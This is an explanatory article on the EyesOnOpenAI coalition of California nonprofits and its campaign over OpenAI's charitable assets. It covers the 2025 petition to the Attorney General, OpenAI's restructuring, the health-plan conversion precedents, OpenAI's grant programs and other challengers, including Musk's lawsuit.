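# The EyesOnOpenAI coalition and the dispute over OpenAI's charitable assets

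## Who formed the coalition, and the health-plan conversions it took as its model

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California nonprofits, charitable foundations and labor groups. It wants the state to establish the full value of the charitable assets behind OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and to put them under the control of a charity independent of the company. Its members have pressed California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, to do this since January 2025. In May 2026 the coalition estimated that the assets were worth at least $180 billion (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit owns equity in the company and has the right to control it, and the parties disagree on whether that right is also a charitable asset. In October 2025 Bonta let OpenAI restructure on conditions that the coalition considers too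 weak.

### OpenAI's structure before 2025, and the law of charities

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. The founders wrote in the charter that OpenAI's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose, and that no part of its income or assets would ever go to a director, officer or other private person. The coalition reproduced this clause in its main legal filing, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and most of the dispute stems from it. In 2020 OpenAI reworded its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity.

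Donations could not pay for the computing power that this research needed. In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders moved most of the staff, research and computing resources into a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled. They called it a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, though it was doubtful that the nonprofit would ever receive much. The petitioners, relying on press accounts, wrote that Microsoft was to take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit received 2 percent. OpenAI had no profits to divide yet. In 2024 it lost about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion.

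Control was therefore the more substantial thing the nonprofit had. Its board used it in November 2023 to fire Altman, the chief executive. Most employees then threatened to quit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, and Altman soon returned.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's reason was that ordinary shares would let it raise capital on the terms its competitors offered. Investors also had reason to press for the change, because the $6.6 billion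 they had put in that October would become debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. The petitioners quote the announcement as saying that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", which seems to contradict The Markup's reading that the announcement stopped short of a plan to move control into the for-profit.

Under charitable trust law, a charity may use its assets only for its stated charitable purpose. California courts apply this rule strictly. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the petitioners cite, an appeals court refused to let a corporation that had run a hospital for years spend its assets on medical clinics instead. The court said the merit of the clinics was not the issue. Because a charity benefits the public, the Attorney General enforces the trust on the public's behalf.

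OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California because its restructuring needed approval in both states, according to Fortune. Its founders had incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware, and Delaware law governs its internal affairs, such as bylaws and board meetings. Its headquarters and operations have always been in California, where it built up its assets and registered with the state Attorney General's charity registry in 2017.

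### From the first inquiry to a named coalition

Bonta's office had begun asking questions before the coalition wrote to it. On December 6, 2024, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin sent OpenAI a letter as part of what the office called an ongoing investigation. He asked about the restructuring plan, how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth, and he wanted answers by January 8. The coalition's first letter is dated January 29. The coalition has since described itself as one of the driving forces that pushed the Attorney General to investigate. Its letters came too late to have started the inquiry, though the coalition may well have helped to keep it going.

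The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) traces the coalition's origins to the period after Altman's firing, when OpenAI began to explore structures that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. According to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, the organizers feared that billions in charitable assets would pass into private hands without enough oversight. KQED's *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California* reported in October 2025 that the group had been making its case for more than a year, which would mean it started by the autumn of 2024. The most visible figures have been Orson Aguilar, chief executive of LatinoProsperity, which works to close the Latino wealth gap, and Fred Blackwell and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation. Catherine Bracy,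 founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, has also often spoken for the group.

Twenty-seven people signed the January letter on behalf of their organizations. About a dozen of the organizations were grantmakers, including the James Irvine Foundation, the California Community Foundation and Omidyar Network; most of the others were civil-rights, community-organizing and economic-justice groups. The signers asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's past and planned operations, and to block the conversion unless all of its charitable assets were "valued appropriately and reserved for public benefit". The San Francisco Foundation's announcement, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), put those assets at as much as $157 billion. Investors had valued the whole company at that amount in October 2024, including the parts that Microsoft and others had a claim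 to, so the figure is only an upper limit on the nonprofit's share.

By the April 9 petition, the group had roughly doubled. Twenty-three of the 27 January organizations signed again; Catalyst California, the Latino Community Foundation, Strategic Actions for a Just Economy and the Weingart Foundation did not. The January list had no unions, but the April list included the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the Western States Council of the food workers' union UFCW, and the United Domestic Workers, along with national groups such as Color of Change and Demos.

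The coalition has never settled on one figure for its size. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) gives "over 50" organizations, while the Economic Security Project's release gives "over 50" in its first paragraph and "more than 60" in its last. The April petition may partly explain the discrepancy. It has 62 entries, but one signatory appears twice, the Kapor organizations take up three lines, and the United Domestic Workers seem to take up two, which leaves a little under 60 separate organizations.

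The campaign began before it had its current name. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that joined the coalition in an open letter to OpenAI that August, called it the "newly-named" EyesOnOpenAI, described it as associated with the San Francisco Foundation, and named Aguilar as a co-chair. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists TechEquity as its parent organization, though this is weaker evidence. It is less clear who pays for the campaign. The April 2025 and May 2026 press releases name no funder, but the April release gives a press contact at the web domain of Raben, a public-affairs firm, so someone was probably paying for professional help. At least one member has since taken OpenAI's money. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit has called itself since October 2025, awarded $450,000 to PICO California, a faith-based organizing network, whose director told The Chronicle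 of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition.

"We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Blackwell said of the coalition in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* in April 2025. He wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent entity at the end of the process, two conditions that come from California's experience with health plans in the 1990s.

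### Health Net and Blue Cross

In a nonprofit conversion, a nonprofit enterprise becomes a for-profit one, and the value of its assets is normally owed to charity. Setting that value is the hard part, because the people proposing the conversion often stand to gain from a low valuation.

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organization, with 840,000 members. Its managers proposed to convert it into a for-profit company that 32 of them would control, with the chairman, Roger Greaves, owning 15 percent. State law required a contribution to a public charity equal to the company's current value, which the managers gave as $108 million. Greaves said that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had independently calculated the figure under guidelines from the state's Department of Corporations. Health Net would pay only $15 million at the outset and the rest over 15 years, out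 of its own future cash. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* also reported that Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the price came to about two and a half years of profit. However, the company had lost $60 million over 1987 and 1988, which a cautious appraiser would have taken into account.

Managers had filed the plan without announcing it. When details got out, Harry Snyder of Consumers Union said that the valuation was too low by tens, if not hundreds, of millions of dollars. The department had been about to rule but postponed its decision, and its chief deputy commissioner said he was re-examining the number. The managers could not convert until the department agreed, and it now had reason to doubt their appraisal.

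The California Wellness Foundation came out of that process in 1992. Gary Yates and Thomas David, its two top executives, wrote in 2000 for Grantmakers In Health that it ended up with three times the company's original figure, largely because of public scrutiny. They had an interest in the story, and their foundation had twice given grants to Consumers Union, but the claim is consistent with the initial value they give for the transaction, about $350 million. The coalition describes the transaction as $300 million in cash plus 80 percent of the new company's stock. The two accounts agree if the stock was initially worth only about $50 million, which is a guess. Yates and David add that the total passed $1 billion after corporate mergers, so if that guess is right, the shares eventually brought the charity more than the cash did.

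Blue Cross of California's conversion took longer. In January 1993 the Department of Corporations approved its plan to put most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sell part of that company to the public. Under the plan, Blue Cross would stay a nonprofit and keep 80 percent of WellPoint, while its board would hold 97.5 percent of the voting shares, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. For a few years, Blue Cross looked much like OpenAI after 2019, a charity controlling a business with outside investors.

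The large endowments came when Blue Cross moved to convert outright. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported that regulators required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charitable purposes. The companies proposed two health charities with about $3 billion between them. WellPoint would pay its shareholders $10 a share in cash. Blue Cross had 80 million shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996), and that implies about $800 million of the $3 billion was in cash, with stock making up most of the rest. The recipients were The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

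Besides the fight over money, Yates and David recalled a long and bitter public argument over the new foundations' corporate structures and the make-up of their boards. Bell draws the coalition's second principle from it, that charitable assets need a board separate from the company that produced them. She also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the public owns such assets. Yates and David would have objected, because they held that a foundation created by a conversion is like any other once the regulator has approved it, and that the term "public trust" has no meaning in California law.

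Two of the three foundations, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, signed both the January letter and the April petition. Richard Tate, who runs The California Wellness Foundation, said in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that his foundation exists because of "forward-thinking Attorneys General". That gives the office too much credit, because the Department of Corporations decided both the Health Net and Blue Cross cases. An attorney general did go to court in 1985 to challenge the $38.6 million valuation of another health plan, FHP International, but the conversion went through anyway. Not everyone involved in the earlier conversions sided with the coalition. Robert Ross, who helped lead the conversion that created The California Endowment, served on OpenAI's advisory commission in 2025.

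### How far the comparison carries

OpenAI rejected the analogy, saying that it was not converting and that the earlier cases rested on section 5914 of the Corporations Code, a statute for health facilities.

The claim about converting has some merit. Health Net became a for-profit company, whereas OpenAI, Inc. would have remained a nonprofit under the December 2024 plan, with shares in the PBC. Blue Cross is a closer parallel, but it only partly supports the claim. Regulators let Blue Cross run a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, for three years and demanded the full stake for charity only when the parent prepared to convert. But Blue Cross kept control of WellPoint during that time, while OpenAI's nonprofit was about to give up control.

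The point about statutes is stronger, because Health Net's managers faced a law that required them to pay a charity the company's full value. The coalition had no equivalent for an AI laboratory and had to rely on general charity law, which is broad. The Government Code gives the Attorney General primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, and its definition of a charity includes out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in California. The Attorney General may investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and may demand records and testimony under oath. These powers are in addition to the office's common-law powers. The petitioners also argued that section 5913 of the Corporations Code had required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General.

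The petitioners concluded from this that Bonta could insist on fair market value, an independent board and loyalty to the original purpose. The demands about value and purpose follow fairly directly from the idea of a charitable trust. The demand that the assets go to a separate charity is harder to derive from that idea. None of the provisions the petitioners quote requires it, so they relied on the health-plan precedents. Their proposal would also have allowed "existing" charities to receive the assets, which would not rule out some of the signatories.

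Valuing OpenAI would be harder, too. An appraiser could compare Health Net's earnings and membership with those of other plans, while OpenAI was losing billions and its worth depended on technology it had yet to build. Its purpose is also harder to pursue through an endowment. A foundation can carry on a health plan's charitable work by making grants for health. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to make sure that a technology turned out well, and it could do so through its control of the laboratory, a means no grantmaker has. The petitioners wanted the price to include the value of that control. But under the rule in *Queen of Angels*, the new owner of the money would have to spend it on making AI safe and beneficial, and could not simply direct it to the housing, schools and wages that many of the signatories work on.

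## The April 2025 petition and how OpenAI answered it

On April 9, 2025, the coalition followed its January letter with a 29-page legal petition to Bonta, which the San Francisco Foundation has published. The signatories explained why they thought OpenAI had broken charity law and what they wanted a court to order. They were responding to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would lose control of the business. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan on May 5, and its lawyers answered the petition on May 15 in a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The lawyers criticized the petitioners for writing that OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. Obsolete, which obtained the letter, pointed out that this had been OpenAI's publicly understood plan in April.

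### The legal arguments

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, so the petitioners had to show that California had authority to act. The internal affairs doctrine normally leaves a corporation's internal regulation to the state that chartered it. The petitioners relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognized an exception where another state has a "more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing that questions of authority and choice of law were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. This left them free to raise the issue later in court.

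The petition's main argument concerned the 2019 transfer to a for-profit partnership. By then the nonprofit had collected tax-exempt donations, including almost $50 million in 2018, hired a team of leading scientists and built GPT-2, a precursor of ChatGPT. The petitioners argued that all of this was subject to a charitable trust, along with the organization that had produced it. They conceded that the transfer was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Their case therefore depended heavily on whether that control was real.

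OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had received fair value. They said it had exchanged its assets for a capped equity stake in the new company, at a price based on an independent valuation requested by the board, and had kept the right to any profits above the investors' caps. They wrote that its charitable assets had since consisted "principally" of this equity, and that nobody had diverted it. That definition leaves out the right to direct the laboratory, which the petitioners considered the most important asset. The lawyers gave no figure for the 2019 valuation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the price was fair. They also said that OpenAI had reported the change to the Attorney General, but the document they cited is an annual registration renewal from November 2020, 20 months after the change.

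OpenAI had an easier time answering some of the cases the petitioners cited. One concerned telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses, and two others concerned charities accused of improperly handing assets to their own members. OpenAI's situation resembles none of these. However, the petitioners had cited the cases mainly for the general rule that a charity's assets are held in trust, which does not depend on those facts.

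The petitioners cited Altman's firing in November 2023 as evidence that the board's control was not real. They wrote that Altman had misled the board about safety processes and had not disclosed owning the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. The board acted on its concerns, but staff and investors forced it to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. The petitioners reasoned that a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive cannot protect a charity's assets. That rule is too general to prove a breach of trust by itself, but the episode is good evidence that the board had formal control without practical control. The petitioners were less careful with some details. They wrote that the board learned of the full release of GPT-2 from Twitter, but the title of the article they cite refers to the launch of ChatGPT.

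OpenAI's lawyers answered that virtually all employees had backed Altman out of dedication to the mission, and that there was "zero support" for the idea that they did it for money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter told Obsolete that this was false. Employees were in the middle of a share sale at the time, and some had millions of dollars at stake. The lawyers also pointed to later reforms, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and five new independent directors. Obsolete found in April 2025, however, that at least seven of the ten board members, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The lawyers did not respond to the allegations about safety processes or the Startup Fund.

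The petitioners also objected to a change in the nonprofit's stated purpose. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning release it for anyone to use. In 2020, after Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, the nonprofit replaced this with a promise to "distribute" the technology. The petitioners argued that, under the rule in *Queen of Angels*, OpenAI could not use assets acquired under the old purpose for the new one. They admitted that serious arguments exist against open-source AI. The words "when applicable" had also always given the board some discretion, so a court might have found no breach. OpenAI's lawyers did not mention the clause. They wrote that the founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, although the certificate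 did not include that wording until 2020.

Federal law also forbids charities from letting their earnings enrich private parties. The petitioners compared OpenAI to a nonprofit that the Tax Court in 1979 called "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" around it. OpenAI's lawyers replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also benefits employees and investors, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes Firefox. The legal structures are comparable, but the lawyers described Google and Yahoo as Mozilla's commercial partners, whereas OpenAI's investors had a claim to most of OpenAI's future profits. The lawyers' stronger argument was that Bonta's own office, in refusing Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf, had recently said that tax-exempt status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

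Finally, the petitioners argued that a PBC is a poor substitute for a charity. A charity has to pursue its purpose, while a PBC's directors only have to balance the company's purpose against other interests. Under the Delaware statute, the directors owe no duty to the public, and owning stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balancing requirement, so an attorney general cannot.

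The May 5 decision weakened this argument, since OpenAI's lawyers could now say that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors. The nonprofit could also remove them at any time for any reason, and it would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. But Obsolete noted that the existing company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The power to fire PBC directors would not change their duty to balance mission and profit while in office. The lawyers described this balancing requirement but did not discuss who would enforce it. In October the attorneys general had OpenAI write the charitable mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain, another group that opposed the original plan.

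OpenAI's specific answers rested on the argument that a laboratory without enough money could not carry out the nonprofit's purpose. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would end up controlling the technology. Obsolete noted that the claim about investors conflicts with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Still, OpenAI did need capital, which is a good reason to offer investors ordinary shares but does not help settle how many shares the nonprofit should get. The lawyers promised the nonprofit only a "substantial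 equity stake".

### The relief sought and the $300 billion figure

The petitioners wanted Bonta to investigate OpenAI, using forensic accounting, and then sue. They hoped a court would halt the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns, and order a full account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed. They wanted the charitable assets, including the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI, valued at no less than $97.4 billion. OpenAI would then have to transfer all of those assets to new or existing charities fully independent of it.

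The minimum came from a February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, made by a group of investors led by Elon Musk. Altman immediately refused it. OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a sham meant to disrupt the company's fundraising. They cited a news report that Musk would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which suggests that buying the assets was not the only aim. A tactical bid is weak evidence of a market price and could be too low or too high. The lawyers also argued that the bid had become irrelevant because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control. That is largely right about the value of control, but the nonprofit was still going to exchange its claim on future profits for shares, and someone had to put a price on that claim.

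In its press release on the petition, the San Francisco Foundation used a much larger figure, "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, and Blackwell spoke of "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". Investors had valued the whole company at $300 billion. By the petitioners' own numbers, the nonprofit's share had to be far smaller. They wrote that Microsoft had a 49 percent ownership stake, which would be worth $147 billion and leave at most $153 billion for the nonprofit, the employees and every other investor together. The nonprofit's 2 percent of profits, taken as a share of $300 billion, would be only $6 billion, but that is too low because it leaves out the profits above the caps and the right of control. The $97.4 billion minimum was about a third of $300 billion and much easier to defend. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* put the Foundation's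 equity at $130 billion in December 2025.

Some critics of OpenAI thought it was a mistake to argue about the price of the nonprofit's control. A former employee, speaking to Obsolete, asked how much a nonprofit that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 should sell it for, if its mission was to make nuclear technology benefit humanity. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, said that no amount of money would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did.

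This is a problem for the coalition as well as for OpenAI's original plan. The petitioners never said clearly whether they wanted independent charities to receive money or control of OpenAI. In the press release, the coalition asked for the "assessed value" of the assets to go to independent charities, which sounds like a sale of control for cash. The petition asks for the transfer of the assets, which could mean giving an independent charity the right to run OpenAI. A charity with that right might have served the original purpose better than the existing board, but one with only the money would have had to influence AI from outside.

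### The decision to keep nonprofit control

Under the plan OpenAI announced on May 5, the for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it and become a large shareholder. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees OpenAI had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

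Investors gave up less than the headlines implied. They would get shares without a cap on returns, and OpenAI could still meet the conditions attached to its recent funding. The finance chief of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, said that for the firm "nothing has really changed". The nonprofit's board could in principle fire Altman again, but Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* considered that extremely unlikely, because the board's membership had almost entirely changed and Altman now controlled it much more tightly.

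The coalition was not satisfied. Blackwell said in a statement collected in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* that the announcement did not address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit", and again called for the assets to go to a separate public trust. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that OpenAI was preserving a status quo that had already failed. Both objections had some merit, since the petitioners' main evidence was about the weakness of the board that would now stay in charge.

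It is uncertain how much the coalition contributed to the change. Altman mentioned civic leaders, and OpenAI executives had met Blackwell and Aguilar that spring, but OpenAI also had reason to be polite to local leaders because it wanted their support. The attorneys general could block the transaction, and Bonta's inquiry began before the coalition sent its first letter. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a group of former employees had also petitioned both attorneys general in April, and Fortune (2025) listed AI safety advocates, competitors, and Musk, who had sued, among the other opponents.

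The content of the decision also suggests that the legal power of the two attorneys general influenced OpenAI more than the coalition did. OpenAI conceded continued nonprofit control, which mattered most to the former employees and to legal critics such as Dorff, but not an independent charity, which was the coalition's distinctive demand. The coalition had addressed its petition only to Bonta, but Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said after the announcement that she would check whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". The coalition probably did make it politically harder for Bonta to accept the original plan.

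### The Nonprofit Commission and the People-First AI Fund

In May, while its lawyers were disputing the petition, OpenAI emailed individual coalition members to propose "a different kind of partnership". The letter to Bonta said that the members' positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. Aguilar forwarded an email and the letter to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was implying the coalition worked with Musk.

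In April OpenAI had set up a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on philanthropy. It named the members on April 15, six days after the petition:

- Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union
- Monica Lozano, president of the College Futures Foundation and a former chair of the Weingart Foundation, which had signed the coalition's January letter
- Robert Ross, former head of The California Endowment
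- Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of the ONE Campaign against poverty

Daniel Zingale, who had worked for two California governors and for The California Endowment, convened the commission. Obsolete observed that its advisers had deep connections in California but no clear experience in AI governance. The commission had 90 days to report to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI invited every petitioner to contribute. Granted AI, a grants directory, says the commission heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders.

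The commission reported in July 2025. That month OpenAI committed $50 million to nonprofits, and its *A People-First AI Fund* linked the decision to the commission's consultations. Organizations could apply from September 8 to October 8 by answering four short questions, and nearly 3,000 did, according to OpenAI. In December the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000 each. It gave the remaining $9.5 million to groups it chose itself. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* names these groups, including Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs.

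The OpenAI Foundation committed another $50 million for 2026. Applicants had to be public charities in the United States, and most needed an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million, according to the Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026). Some community foundations and other regranting organizations could also apply. On October 1, 2026, the Foundation chose 163 organizations in 35 states and Washington, D.C., working in community services, the arts and local journalism. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the recipients, which include a legal aid office in Bakersfield and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

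Aguilar called the commission "a calculated PR stunt", and a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the focus on California felt "like a bribe" to the state's nonprofit sector. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval when it announced the commission's members, and wondered whether the philanthropy would lead nonprofits to buy OpenAI's own products. The timing of the fund also supports the critics. Applications closed less than three weeks before Bonta settled with OpenAI, so for much of that autumn thousands of nonprofits were hoping for money from a company under review. The budget limit would have excluded the large foundations that helped lead the coalition, but probably few of its smaller members.

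Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, defended the effort as a way to give nonprofits AI tools and help them spend less on overhead. How the Foundation ran the fund answers some of the criticism. Most of the grants were unrestricted, and recipients did not have to use OpenAI's products or any other AI tool. The Foundation paid out the money and then doubled the commitment after Bonta's decision, when it no longer needed his approval for the restructuring. PICO California took a Foundation grant and stayed in the coalition.

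Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, made a different objection. She said that the philanthropy could do a lot of good but would make the nonprofit "a typical corporate foundation", which was not its original purpose. The 2020 wording of that purpose covers distributing the benefits of AI, so grants like these probably fall within it. The two rounds total $100 million, or about 0.06 percent of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put at $167 billion.

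## Other challengers, Musk's lawsuit and the subpoenas

EyesOnOpenAI was one of several critics pressing the same officials. The consumer group Public Citizen had written to Bonta a year before the coalition did. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and set up a competitor, xAI, in 2023, first sued in February 2024. In April 2025, the month of the coalition's petition, a group of law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. All of them thought the nonprofit had lost control of the company or was about to, but they disagreed about the remedy. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the other critics and used his lawsuit to try to find out.

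### What each group wanted

On January 9, 2024, about seven weeks after Altman's return, Public Citizen (2024) asked Bonta to investigate whether he should dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. Robert Weissman, the group's president, wrote that the for-profit side had won the fight over Altman and that the nonprofit might no longer be serving its purpose. California's Corporations Code lets the Attorney General sue to dissolve a nonprofit for failing to serve its purpose. The assets would then have to go to a charity with the same or similar purposes, and Weissman wanted them to endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety.

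This letter contains much of the case the coalition later made. Weissman cited the Blue Cross conversion as a blueprint and explained why the right to control OpenAI should cost more than control of an ordinary company. Buyers usually pay a premium for control because it lets them change how a business is managed. OpenAI's operating agreement put the mission first, so a buyer would also gain the freedom to run the company for profit. At the time, the nonprofit reported assets of about $18.5 million, while an employee share sale valued the company at $86 billion.

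By autumn 2024 Weissman valued the charitable assets at well over $30 billion. Press reports then suggested that OpenAI would keep the nonprofit and pay it for giving up control. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Weissman told both attorneys general that the payment should go to a new charity. He did not believe the nonprofit could bargain honestly, because Altman sat on its board and would be running the company on the other side of the deal. He also objected to payment in shares. At a $150 billion valuation, $30 billion would be a fifth of the company, and Weissman thought this would give control back to a board that had already failed. He overstated the power of a fifth of the shares, though that stake could have made the nonprofit the largest shareholder.

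In *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) shared Weissman's low opinion of the board but wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Their co-signers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten signatories had worked at OpenAI. They wrote that fair market value was "not the core question". In their view, no sum could now buy as much influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the nonprofit already had, so a sale would set back its mission. They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which a Delaware court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose.

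The signatories also anticipated OpenAI's argument that it had to keep up with its competitors, which assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. They thought OpenAI's record made that hard to believe, citing rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give its safety team 20 percent of its computing power. They wrote that OpenAI differed from its competitors most in its legal duty to put humanity first, which the restructuring would remove. This is a good reply to the general argument about competition, but a weaker one to the narrower point that OpenAI needed capital. On that point, the signatories did note that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required an end to nonprofit control.

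They did not think stopping the restructuring would be enough, because the existing safeguards had not kept OpenAI's managers from trying to remove those safeguards. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the board's decision, and to make sure most directors had no financial interest in the company. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget.

| | Control of OpenAI | Money | Who would run the charity |
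|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Sell it, at a premium | More than $30 billion, for AI ethics and safety | A new, independent charity |
| *Not for Private Gain* | Keep it in the nonprofit | Keep the caps on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | The existing nonprofit, with a reformed board |
| EyesOnOpenAI | Value it and transfer it, though the petition is unclear about whether this means a sale | At least $97.4 billion | New or existing charities independent of OpenAI |

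While OpenAI was planning to end nonprofit control, all of these groups could ask Bonta to stop it. They also agreed that the people overseeing the charitable assets should have no stake in the company. They would have disagreed if OpenAI had offered a very high price for control. Public Citizen would probably have accepted if the money went to a new charity, and the coalition might have too, but the signatories of *Not for Private Gain* would have considered any sale a failure. OpenAI's decision of May 5, 2025 to keep nonprofit control therefore gave the signatories much of what they wanted, and it left Public Citizen and the coalition with no sale to set a price for. An independent charity with the right to run OpenAI might have satisfied both the coalition and the *Not for Private Gain* group, but the coalition never clearly asked for one.

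### The August 2025 open letter

On August 4, 2025, EyesOnOpenAI, the lead authors of *Not for Private Gain* and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, published an open letter to OpenAI. More than 100 people and organizations signed it at first, including over 50 professors and nine former members of OpenAI's staff. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left the board after Altman's return, also signed. The signatories asked seven questions, and Encode listed their subjects:

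- OpenAI's legal duty to put its charitable mission first
- whether the nonprofit would lose its power
- board members' possible financial conflicts of interest
- the caps on investors' profits
- the commercialization of AGI
- OpenAI's commitment to its Charter, in which it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first
- the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company

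By this time OpenAI had said the nonprofit would stay in control but had published few details. The organizers also worried about reports that OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, under which the nonprofit would decide what happened to AGI.

The questions are much closer to *Not for Private Gain* than to the coalition's petition. Most repeat matters that Hedley and colleagues had urged the attorneys general to investigate in April. The coalition signed the letter even though the seven subjects did not include its main demands, the valuation of the charitable assets and their transfer to a separate charity. This was a sensible compromise for groups with different aims, since all of them needed to know what powers and profits the nonprofit would keep. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

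### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He first sued in a California state court and moved to federal court in August 2024. Within days of the first filing, Weissman cited Musk's allegation that OpenAI had, for commercial reasons, stopped publishing details of how it trained its models, in Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

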